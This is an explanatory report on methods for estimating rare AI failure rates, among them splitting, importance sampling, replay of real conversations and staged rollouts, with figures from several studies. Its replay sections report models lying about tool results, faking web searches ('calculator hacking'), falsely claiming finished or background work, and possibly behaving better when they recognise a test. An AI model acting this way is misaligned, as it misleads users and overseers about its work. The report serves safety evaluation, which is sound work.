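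P(s ≥ Lₖ) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

The tester starts with 1,000 ordinary runs and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of those 100 scores becomes the first level. The tester then makes random changes to the 100 runs, rejecting any change that drops a run's score below the level, until there are 1,000 runs again. The best 100 of these set the next level, and so on.

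A probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six steps of 0.1. With 1,000 runs, the squared relative error of each step is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Adding up the six steps gives

relative error = √(6 × 0.009) ≈ 23%

from 6,000 runs. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy.

That calculation assumes that the runs within each step, and the errors of different steps, are independent. Neither assumption is quite true, because all the runs after the first step descend from a few survivors and resemble them. If 1,000 such runs give only as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error rises to about 43%. This is still far better than direct sampling, but a tester who reports 23% understates the error.

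Worse, the score can steer splitting away from some failures. If a photo tool sometimes replaces a face with a completely different one, with no intermediate stage, the highest-scoring early runs may be no closer to that failure than the rest. Splitting will then keep sampling slightly distorted faces and may never find the replaced ones.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Two photo tools can have the same failure rate F of 1 in 10,000 but fail in very different ways. The first might fail every time on one upload in 10,000 and never on the others, while the second might fail on every upload once in 10,000 runs. A tester could measure the second tool's failure rate by running a single photo many times. For the first tool, a tester who knew p(x) exactly for 1,000 random photos would still see only zeros about 90% of the time.

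Some methods keep the input x fixed and steer the output to estimate p(x), the probability that the system fails on that input. Others steer the choice of input to estimate how often an input that causes failure will arrive. A vendor could also draw real uploads at random and steer only the outputs, which would reduce the number of runs needed for each upload but not the number of uploads needed.

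### Language models and rare inputs

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set out the problem of rare inputs for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe Wu and Hilton's setup and use the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The input is a string of randomly chosen tokens, and the model always outputs the next token with the highest predicted probability. The rare event is the model outputting one particular token, which happens with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The models had only one, two or four layers, small enough for Wu and Hilton to run 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and count how often the models output each token.

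Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for strings likely to produce the chosen token. Another worked with activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. It split each activation into a part that favored the chosen token and a remainder, then combined every part with every remainder. This turns 1,000 activations into a million combinations, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

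Parulekar and Liu compared these methods in July 2026 with a form of splitting that also works on activations. Its score is the margin by which the chosen token beats its closest rival, and it sets its levels from the scores it finds as it runs. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no string that worked and so estimated zero. Recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

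Which method is best depends on how much an underestimate matters. Common measures of error are undefined or infinite when the estimate is zero, so Parulekar and Liu proposed another. For a true probability P and an estimate E, the penalty is

∫ from P to E of (t − P) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

This is a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's best estimate gives the lowest expected penalty. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when E is zero. When α is about 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and splitting did best or nearly tied for best at all three model sizes. At α = 2, underestimates are penalized more, and the recombination method did best because it tended to overestimate. A vendor deciding whether a product is safe to release may prefer overestimates.

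None of this shows that splitting would work on a full-sized model. The method draws activations from a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to real ones, so it can find failures that no actual text would cause. Even the true values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs.

In September 2026, Eshra and colleagues applied splitting to whole prompts and much larger models. Their method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a 40-token prompt, using a small language model's numerical representation of words. It then changes the numbers step by step to find prompts that produce longer and longer answers. Because it needs only the prompts and answers, it also works on commercial models.

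Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 prompts to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, would produce 20,000 tokens or more for about 1 prompt in 3,000. Under the ideal error formula for splitting, direct sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to be as accurate. In four other settings, the average of five RareTrap runs agreed with direct sampling. They did not compare the two methods on much rarer events, and they warn that the current version of RareTrap can be biased when several prompts have exactly the same score.

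A more serious limitation is that the prompts are strings of tokens that hardly anyone would type, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones sent to Claude. Researchers can use the resulting probabilities to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but Eshra and colleagues say these probabilities do not estimate how often users would see the behavior.

### Language models and rare outputs

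Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and look for rare answers to it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (February 2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues studied TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. They asked how often it continues a story about a rhinoceros with text that is very hard to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. They also looked for continuations to which the model assigned an extremely high or low probability.

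The method multiplies the probability of each continuation by e^(−λφ), where φ is the continuation's readability score and λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. The researchers can't sample from this distribution directly, so they cut an existing continuation at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to a rule that gradually brings the samples in line with the distribution. They then combine samples made with different values of λ and correct for the steering.

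Using about 400 million tokens per approach, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. It also found examples of the hardest texts, including one in which a character's name kept repeating the syllable "ru". But in the most extreme range, doubling the number of steps sometimes changed an estimate by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues later tested the method on events of known probability, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

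In April, Angell and colleagues showed that testing each request only once can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer when they sampled one answer to each, but 74% did so at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

To estimate these probabilities with fewer answers, the researchers built a proposal model by weakening the original model's internal signal associated with refusing a request. They kept the proposal close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. They also tested for sycophancy and invented facts, using questions that invite such answers. Across these tests, importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

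This comparison covers only probabilities large enough to measure with 10,000 answers, and it leaves out requests that produced no harmful answers. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of about 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked them by direct sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights and examples of the failure.

Those examples may be hard to find when the failure is rare. In September, Yang and colleagues therefore presented iterative unalignment, which trains a copy of the model toward the failure without examples of it. A separate, easier signal guides the training. For an agent that deletes important data, the signal could be the probability of issuing any delete command, while the estimate counts only harmful deletions. The training also keeps the copy from concentrating on a few kinds of failure, because that would produce the large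 weights described earlier.

They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used for training. After training, each estimate on GPT-2 took only 128 samples. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar versions of a product.

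If the training signal doesn't cover one way of failing, the copy may rarely fail that way, and the estimate will usually be too low. Testers can't use the weights they observe to detect a kind of failure that never appeared in the sample. The events in these tests were also chosen because their probabilities could be checked, which isn't possible for most failures that vendors care about.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) returns to sampling from the unmodified model. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at regular intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies answers in groups with few and drops some from groups with many. Each group keeps its total weight, so poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias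 it.

The main test used TinyStories-33M and an opening that leads to a toxic story about 12.4 times in a million. Each estimate used 14,336 stories.

| Method | Average estimate, per million | Spread between runs, per million | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.18 times |
| Groups by toxicity so far | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.38 times |
| Groups by the model's internal state at the latest token, then by toxicity | 11.9 | 29.3 | 1.01 times |
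| Groups by its average internal state, then by toxicity | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.16 times |
| Steered model, as in Angell and colleagues | 16.7 | 37.2 | not given |

The best version in the table was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but the spread of its estimates was still larger than the probability it was measuring. Grouping by toxicity alone did worse than direct sampling, because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its beginning.

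Direct sampling with 14,336 stories would have a spread of about 29 per million, so the steered model also did worse than no steering. It produced plenty of failures (45% of its stories were toxic), so uneven weights are the likely explanation. The developers of a competing method ran this test on one opening and one tiny model, but the result shows that the 10- to 20-fold gain Angell and colleagues found does not carry over automatically.

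Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, where their method came closer to the reference values than the steered model did. But the three requests they report in most detail succeeded between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time, so these failures were not very rare. For a request about disinformation that succeeded 2.59% of the time, the method's estimates had a spread of 0.52 percentage points, compared with a standard error of 0.50 points for the same number of ordinary answers.

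Grouping by internal states has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. After one set of runs, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made failures more than six times as common, and recalculated all the estimates from the existing stories. The steered model's estimate was 58% too low, because that model had rarely produced the milder stories that the new definition included. Estimates from groups based on internal states were off by 1% to 2%. A vendor whose policy on acceptable output is still changing could reuse its tests in the same way.

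### Why photos and recordings are harder

A vendor could adapt some of these methods for a fixed photo. Many image generators start from random noise with an exactly known distribution, so the vendor of a restoration tool built on one could steer the noise and calculate the weights. The vendor would need control of the software, which customers of another company's API often lack.

Steering the choice of photo is much harder. Each test result has to be weighted by D(x)/q(x), where D(x) is the probability that a customer uploads photo x and q(x) is the probability that the test uses it. A language model's probability for a sentence can be calculated by multiplying its probabilities for each token, but no one can calculate the probability that a customer will upload a particular water-stained wedding photo or a recording of a particular child talking on a bus. A vendor may be able to estimate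 how common scans are among its uploads and weight its test accordingly, but this does not give the probability of any single scan.

Splitting has the same problem. When a tester alters a surviving photo to make a new one, the altered photos must appear as often as they would among real uploads that reached the same level. Without D(x), the tester can't tell whether a change made the photo more typical or turned it into something no customer would send.

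The usual solution is to replace real inputs with artificial ones whose probabilities are known. The simplest way is to take real photos and add blur, noise or rotation in random amounts, with chosen probabilities for each amount. The estimate holds for those photos and those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu note that Webb and colleagues applied splitting to computer vision in 2019 by making random changes to input images.

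A generative model can produce more varied inputs by turning a list of random numbers into a new photo or voice. The vendor knows the probability distribution of those numbers, so it can apply importance sampling and splitting to them instead of to the photos, much as RareTrap does with prompts.

No one can write down the probability of every street scene either, so developers of self-driving cars often use simulators. A simulator describes a scene with a limited set of variables, such as the speed of a car that cuts in and the distance it leaves. Developers can estimate from recorded traffic how often different values occur, then make dangerous ones more common in the test and weight the results to correct for this. For a voice product, the variables could be the speaker's age, the distance to the microphone and the noise in the room.

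Each of these substitutes gives the failure rate on the artificial mix G instead of on the deployment mix D. Because p(x) is always between 0 and 1,

|F(D) − F(G)| ≤ the largest difference between D and G in the probability of any set of inputs.

This limit helps with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 only if the probability of every possible set of photos is the same in both mixes to within about 1 in 100,000. A vendor would need an enormous sample of real uploads to confirm this.

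Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 runs on the kinds of photos a generator can produce. But 1% of real uploads are of a kind the generator never produces, such as phone pictures of torn prints, and the system fails on these once in 200 runs. The true failure rate is then about 6 in 100,000, six times the simulated rate.

RareTrap shows how large this error can be. When Eshra and colleagues built prompts for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 from the model's own representation of words, 54.5% led to extremely long answers, compared with 0.93% when they used a small Qwen model's representation. The ideal sampling error for the lower figure is about 13%, so the choice of generator mattered far more than the number of runs.

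In the earlier tests on recordings and documents, real children's voices and real photos of pages were also much harder for AI systems than the artificial versions, which suggests that simulators can underestimate failure rates. A simulator can overestimate them, however, if its designers include more damage or danger than users encounter.

Recorded traffic contains few extreme events, so the probabilities are least certain where a crash is most likely. The simulated camera images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the car's software. And the simulator can't produce an event that its designers left out, such as a mattress falling from a truck.

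A vendor can compare how often common failures occur on simulated and real inputs, since both rates are large enough to measure directly. If the rates differ, the simulator needs work. Similar rates are encouraging, but a simulator that reproduces ordinary blur may still lack the unusual photos that cause the rarest failures. Simulated inputs are more reliable for finding failures than for estimating their frequency, because a tester can look at a generated photo that broke the tool and judge whether a customer might upload something like it.

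## Reweighting tests and replaying real user inputs

A vendor that knows what share of its uploads are scans can give scans more weight in a test that contained too few of them. If it has also kept the uploads, it can run a new model on a random sample of them before release.

### Reweighting by stratum

Survey researchers correct an unrepresentative sample by measuring each group separately and then averaging the results with the groups' true shares. They call this post-stratification. For a product test, the estimate is

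estimate of F(deployment) = Σ [deployment share of g] · [failures in g / test inputs in g].

In the portrait and scan example, scans make up 2% of the test and 30% of uploads. Suppose the vendor tests 100,000 photos and sees 1 failure among 98,000 portraits and 10 among 2,000 scans. The uncorrected failure rate is 0.011%. Weighting each type by its share of uploads gives 0.70 × 1/98,000 + 0.30 × 10/2,000, or about 0.15%, which matches the tool's true rate in deployment.

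Measuring the deployment shares takes little work because the vendor only has to sort uploads into groups, not restore them or grade the results. *Mandoline* (2021), a method for evaluating models under distribution shift, combines a graded test set with an ungraded sample from deployment and divides both according to rules that its users write. If the vendor correctly sorts 1,000 random uploads, its estimate of the share of scans will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points, which changes the estimated failure rate by less than 0.01 points.

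Failure rates within strata are much harder to measure. In a test of 1,000 photos with 20 scans, there is about a 90% chance that no scan fails, and reweighting zero failures gives zero. If one scan does fail, the estimate jumps to 1.5%, ten times the true rate. The standard error of the reweighted estimate is

√( Σ w(g)² · r(g) · (1 − r(g)) / n(g) ),

where w(g) is the deployment share of stratum g and n(g) is the number of test inputs from it. With 20 scans, the standard error is 0.47 percentage points, three times the failure rate itself. With 300 scans among the 1,000 photos, it falls to 0.12 points, and with 900 scans to 0.07. The best test for estimating the deployment rate is therefore mostly scans, even though most uploads are portraits.

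*CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, likewise recommends taking more items from strata that have a large weight or vary a lot. It also recommends using a pilot sample, not the final test results, to set the number of items per stratum. Its error bound depends on the sum of w(g)²/n(g). In the test with 20 scans, the scans contribute 90% of that sum.

If the test contains no scans, the formula divides zero by zero. The vendor can conclude only that the failure rate in deployment lies between 0.0007%, if scans never fail, and about 30%, if they always do. Software that drops the empty stratum and rescales the other shares to 100% would report the portraits' rate, 0.001%, without showing that scans were missing. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) therefore defines its deployment-weighted scores only where every kind of input in deployment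 can also occur in the test. It also assumes that inputs of the same kind give the same results in the test and in deployment, which may not hold if flatbed scans and phone pictures of prints are counted as one kind.

*Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) describes a system that rejects a post-stratified result if any stratum has fewer than 50 users and watches for changes in the strata's sizes. A minimum of 50 may be enough for comparing spending between customer groups, but it is far too low for detecting rare failures. If 1 scan in 200 fails, a sample of 50 scans would show no failures 78% of the time.

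Another remedy is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a small group toward the results for other groups. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) uses it to estimate the quality of a language model's answers when few users leave ratings. Pooling makes estimates steadier, but if the small group is much harder than the rest, it moves the estimate in the wrong direction. For example, if a test included 20 scans with no failures, pooling them with 980 portraits would make scans look about as safe as portraits.

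### Replaying conversations with a new model

Reweighting works only for strata the vendor has thought of. Replay avoids this problem because a large random sample of real inputs contains the common kinds in about the right proportions. If the restoration vendor replayed 100,000 uploads, it would see about 150 failures even if nobody there had thought about scans.

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

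1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of bad behavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each behavior and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
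5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Here the conditioning input x is the whole conversation so far, and the forecast is the average of p(x) over the old model's deployment distribution. The method simulates only one reply per conversation. Simulating several did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four releases: the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A language model graded replies for 20 behaviors. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and nine involved misaligned conduct, such as lying about the results of a tool.

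The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared replay with the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards. When the real rate of a behavior changed by at least 1.5-fold between releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. All 13 cases involved disallowed content, the only kind of behavior the difficult prompts covered.

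Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. Replay's advantage is therefore smaller than in the headline figures, although large changes are the ones a vendor most needs to predict.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremist content. No model produced extremist content on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Replay got all three directions right, but from so few cases that luck may have helped.

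Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a behavior with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
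|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was almost exactly right, but for the last three behaviors in the table, the vendor would have done better to assume no change. Across all 20 behaviors, replay came closer than that assumption for 11, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no statistical evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66).

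Most rates were fairly stable, so a prediction of no change is hard to improve on. Replay was closer than that prediction for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. A vendor that always assumes no change will also get no warning when a rate does change.

In the April forecasts, replay was more accurate than difficult prompts for 8 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found a mistake that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. Once they corrected it, replay was more accurate for 6 of 9 (p = 0.047). They do not count this result as confirmation because they made the correction so late.

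Models also have more trouble recognizing replay as a test than they do with traditional tests, which is another of its advantages. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a traditional test will underestimate its failure rate even when the topics match real use.

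### Where the largest errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. A change in what users asked for or a difference between the simulation and the real product could have caused this.

To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations from its own deployment. The model and the mix of inputs then matched real use, so apart from chance, any remaining error came from the test environment. They measured the effect of changed inputs by comparing these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

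Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so for calculator hacking, the environment alone must have made the forecast at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's, and they have since corrected this.

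This result weakens the case built on premise 2. Conversations from an earlier release were a good enough substitute for future ones that the change in inputs did only modest harm. It also exposes a gap in the argument, because the formula for strata assumed that each stratum fails equally often in the test and in deployment. Let r′(g) be the failure rate of stratum g in the test environment. Then

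F(deployment) − forecast = Σ [new share of g − old share of g] · r(g) + Σ [old share of g] · [r(g) − r′(g)].

Premise 2 concerns only the change in shares. In OpenAI's worst forecasts, the difference between r(g) and r′(g) mattered more, and choosing better inputs would not have removed it. A photo vendor could create the same kind of difference by testing full-size files when its app compresses every picture before sending it to the model.

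However, the 2.5-fold limit comes from changes in ChatGPT conversations over a few months, between successive versions of one established product. It is weak evidence of how far a vendor's hand-picked photos differ from what customers upload. Errors should be small when the old mix already contains nearly everything in the new one. If scans rose from 30% to 60% of uploads between two versions of the restoration tool, its failure rate would only double. The error in the original example was 14-fold because scans were so rare in the test.

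The study also left out conversations with file attachments, because OpenAI's processing software could not handle them. It therefore provides no direct evidence about uploaded photos and documents. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API use and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

Even within ChatGPT, inputs may be less stable than the 2.5-fold figure suggests. The rates of many behaviors varied more from week to week within a single release than from one release to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users were not necessarily the cause. The researchers conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

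### Failures too rare for replay

Replay can still miss rare failures if the sample is too small. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. OpenAI says the practical limit of its experiments is behaviors that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages.

The limit is higher for failures that nobody has thought to look for. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations after release and assumed that their automated search would notice any new behavior with at least ten examples. If so, they could rule out only new behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000. The only evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before that release, but calculator hacking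 was fairly common, so this doesn't show that the search would notice rare behaviors.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to cause problems and then correct for the imbalance, as in importance sampling. A photo vendor could do this by replaying mostly scans and reweighting the results. The vendor would still learn nothing about inputs that customers send only in response to a new feature.

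### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, so OpenAI's researchers tested whether public conversations could take their place. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to their release. The researchers had each of three GPT-5-series models write a new last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

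The mean error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old and came from another website, so these results are further evidence that a moderate mismatch in text inputs does not necessarily ruin an estimate.

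Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found larger errors in some cases. In their results, 95% of the forecasts were off by no more than about 11-fold in either direction. WildChat did worst on six agent-related behaviors, such as claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background. Raw errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. That ratio probably depends on a few extreme cases, since the reported mean error for all misaligned behaviors was only 3.6-fold.

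This is probably because people now use chatbots for work that hardly appears in WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. So the public data was a reasonable substitute only where use had changed little, as premise 2 predicts.

For images, the closest public equivalent is the collection that Chou and colleagues made from Chatbot Arena. Researchers can run new models on its pictures. OpenAI has compared failure rates on WildChat with those of a commercial product, but nobody has done the same for this collection.

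### Later replays and the missing attachments

OpenAI now uses replay in its system cards. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The median error from the test environment was only 1.2-fold, which suggests that the improvements since the earlier study worked.

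A vendor that keeps improving its test can lose the ability to check the test's earlier forecasts. OpenAI could not report in the card how accurate its previous forecasts, for GPT-5.5, had been, because it had since changed its simulation so much that they were no longer comparable with the new measurements.

This replay also excluded "multi-modal conversations", which involve more than text. OpenAI tested image inputs separately, with a fixed set of disallowed requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does the same.

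The nearest thing to a replay with attachments is OpenAI's work on its coding agent, Codex, which reads and changes files. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulates the results of the agent's actions. In an early experiment with about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees, a judge saw a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original record, the project's files from that time and other past results, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

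For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 such tasks. Thirty-four of the new model's attempts were flagged for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation was less convincing than before, with the judge choosing the simulated record 42.6% of the time. OpenAI warns that employees' tasks differ from customers', so the result does not directly measure safety in public use.

These tasks show that a vendor can replay work on files if it carefully rebuilds the files' surroundings. But no one appears to have published a replay of a representative sample of customers' photos, recordings or documents, with the forecasts checked after release. OpenAI's test of GPT-Live on consenting users' audio comes close, but the company chose those conversations for their difficulty.

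Replay should be easier in some ways for a photo tool than for a chatbot, because each upload usually leads to one output, with no earlier conversation or web search to reproduce. But the vendor needs the original file, and a log may hold only a smaller copy. The log may also leave out failed uploads, and then a replay would not show what the tool does when a picture is missing.

### Privacy and consent

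OpenAI limited its study to users who let it use their data to improve models. Software removed account details and other identifying information before the replay, and the researchers published only overall rates. These precautions are harder to apply to photos, voices and documents.

A name can often be deleted from a typed question without changing what the user wants, but the faces that identify people in a family portrait are also what the tool has to restore. Blurring them would protect the family but make the replay useless. Leaving out every picture with a face isn't fully reliable either, because Chou and colleagues warn that the automated detectors they used for this make mistakes.

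A voice also identifies its owner. A vendor could have a speech generator read out the transcript, but this would remove the hesitations and other features that make real speech hard to recognize. Software can replace names and account numbers with invented ones more cleanly in typed documents than in a handwritten letter or a creased photo of a medical record. In each case, removing personal information can change p(x), so the vendor could be measuring the failure rate on a different kind of input.

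Consenting users often submit material that involves other people. A group photo shows other people, a phone call records whoever is talking in the background, and a contract has at least two parties. Visitors to Chatbot Arena accept terms that let the site store and release their conversations, but the other people in their pictures have not agreed to those terms.

Replay can also give a wrong estimate when customers who consent to it upload different pictures from those who refuse. Suppose 60% of the restoration tool's customers allow replay, and scans are 20% of their uploads but 45% of everyone else's. The true share of scans is then 30%, and a replay would put the failure rate at about 0.10% instead of 0.15%. The vendor could correct this by reweighting if it were allowed to count the other customers' scans without keeping them, but reweighting could not account for a kind of picture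 that only those customers upload.

Grading is also a problem, because the best way to deal with false flags is to have people check them, and here that would mean employees looking at customers' medical scans and family photos. A vendor could ask customers for separate permission, or rely on an automated grader whose mistakes it has measured on other pictures.

Replay normally requires the vendor to keep the uploads, but some photo tools may promise to delete them immediately. Such a vendor could instead run the new model while it still has the picture, show the customer only the old model's result, and keep nothing but the grade. This stores less private material, but the vendor would still be testing on customers' pictures and should ask them first.

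## Staged rollouts

In a shadow run, a new model processes live uploads, but customers see only the old model's results. Other staged releases show some customers the new results, which exposes them to any failures but also reveals how they react.

### Four ways to release gradually

| Type | Who sees the new version's output | What the vendor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | No customers | How the new version handles current inputs |
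| Limited alpha | A small group of volunteers or invited users | How those people use it and what they complain about |
| Percentage rollout | A random share of users, raised in steps | Whether the new version makes anything worse |
| A/B test | A random share of users, usually fixed | Whether the new version is a success |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers systems that learn by trial and error, places the shadow run after offline tests and simulations and before any live release. In a shadow run, the new model processes real users' inputs, but users see only the old model's output. The run therefore can't show whether customers would notice a wrong face. In a conversation, it can test only one reply at a time, because the user responds to the old model.

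Percentage rollouts and A/B tests both split users at random, but for different purposes. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) describe a rollout system from Uber. They explain that a standard A/B test has one fixed stage and a single analysis at the end, while a rollout has several stages and software that continuously checks for problems.

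Engineers also use the term "canarying", which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a canary may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarizes, but an agent that changes records may need a shadow run or human approval of its actions.

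### One rollout from start to finish

Zhao and colleagues give an example plan with five one-day stages. The table applies this plan to the invented restoration tool, assuming customers upload 10,000 photos a day. It shows the expected failures at the tool's true failure rate of about 0.15% and at a much lower rate.

| Day | Share of users with the new version | Uploads it receives | Failures at 0.15% | Failures at 1 in 100,000 |
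|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 5% | 500 | 0.75 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 20% | 2,000 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 50% | 5,000 | 7.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 100% | 10,000 | 15 | 0.1 |

For the first four days, an equally large control group keeps the old version. On day 2, for example, 5% of users have the new version, 5% are controls, and the other 90% keep the old version but are not part of the comparison. Google warns against comparing the periods before and after a release. For a photo tool, that comparison could mislead because customers may upload more old family photos during a holiday week.

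Uber's example tracks the share of sessions with a successful login, an order or a crash. None of these would reveal a wrong face, because the software would still run normally and return a picture. The restoration vendor would need measures such as complaints, repeated attempts on the same photo, or an automated comparison of each restored face with the original. Google recommends perhaps a dozen measures at most, since each needs its own definition of acceptable behavior and can cause false alarms.

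Before the rollout, the vendor decides how large a change must be to matter. If the new version does significantly worse than the control group, the system alerts the developers, and either they or the software pauses or reverses the release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* adds that someone must have explicit authority to stop the release. Otherwise, a team could spend days arguing about an alert while customers keep receiving bad pictures.

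Reversing a rollout relies on a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off for chosen users. Turning the flag off returns everyone to the old version, but it does not undo what has already happened outside the software. For example, an agent may have sent an email, or a customer may have printed a badly restored portrait for a funeral.

If engineers repair the new version during the rollout, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* generally recommends treating the repaired version as a new candidate. Good results from before the repair then no longer count in full, and the vendor may have to start again at 1%.

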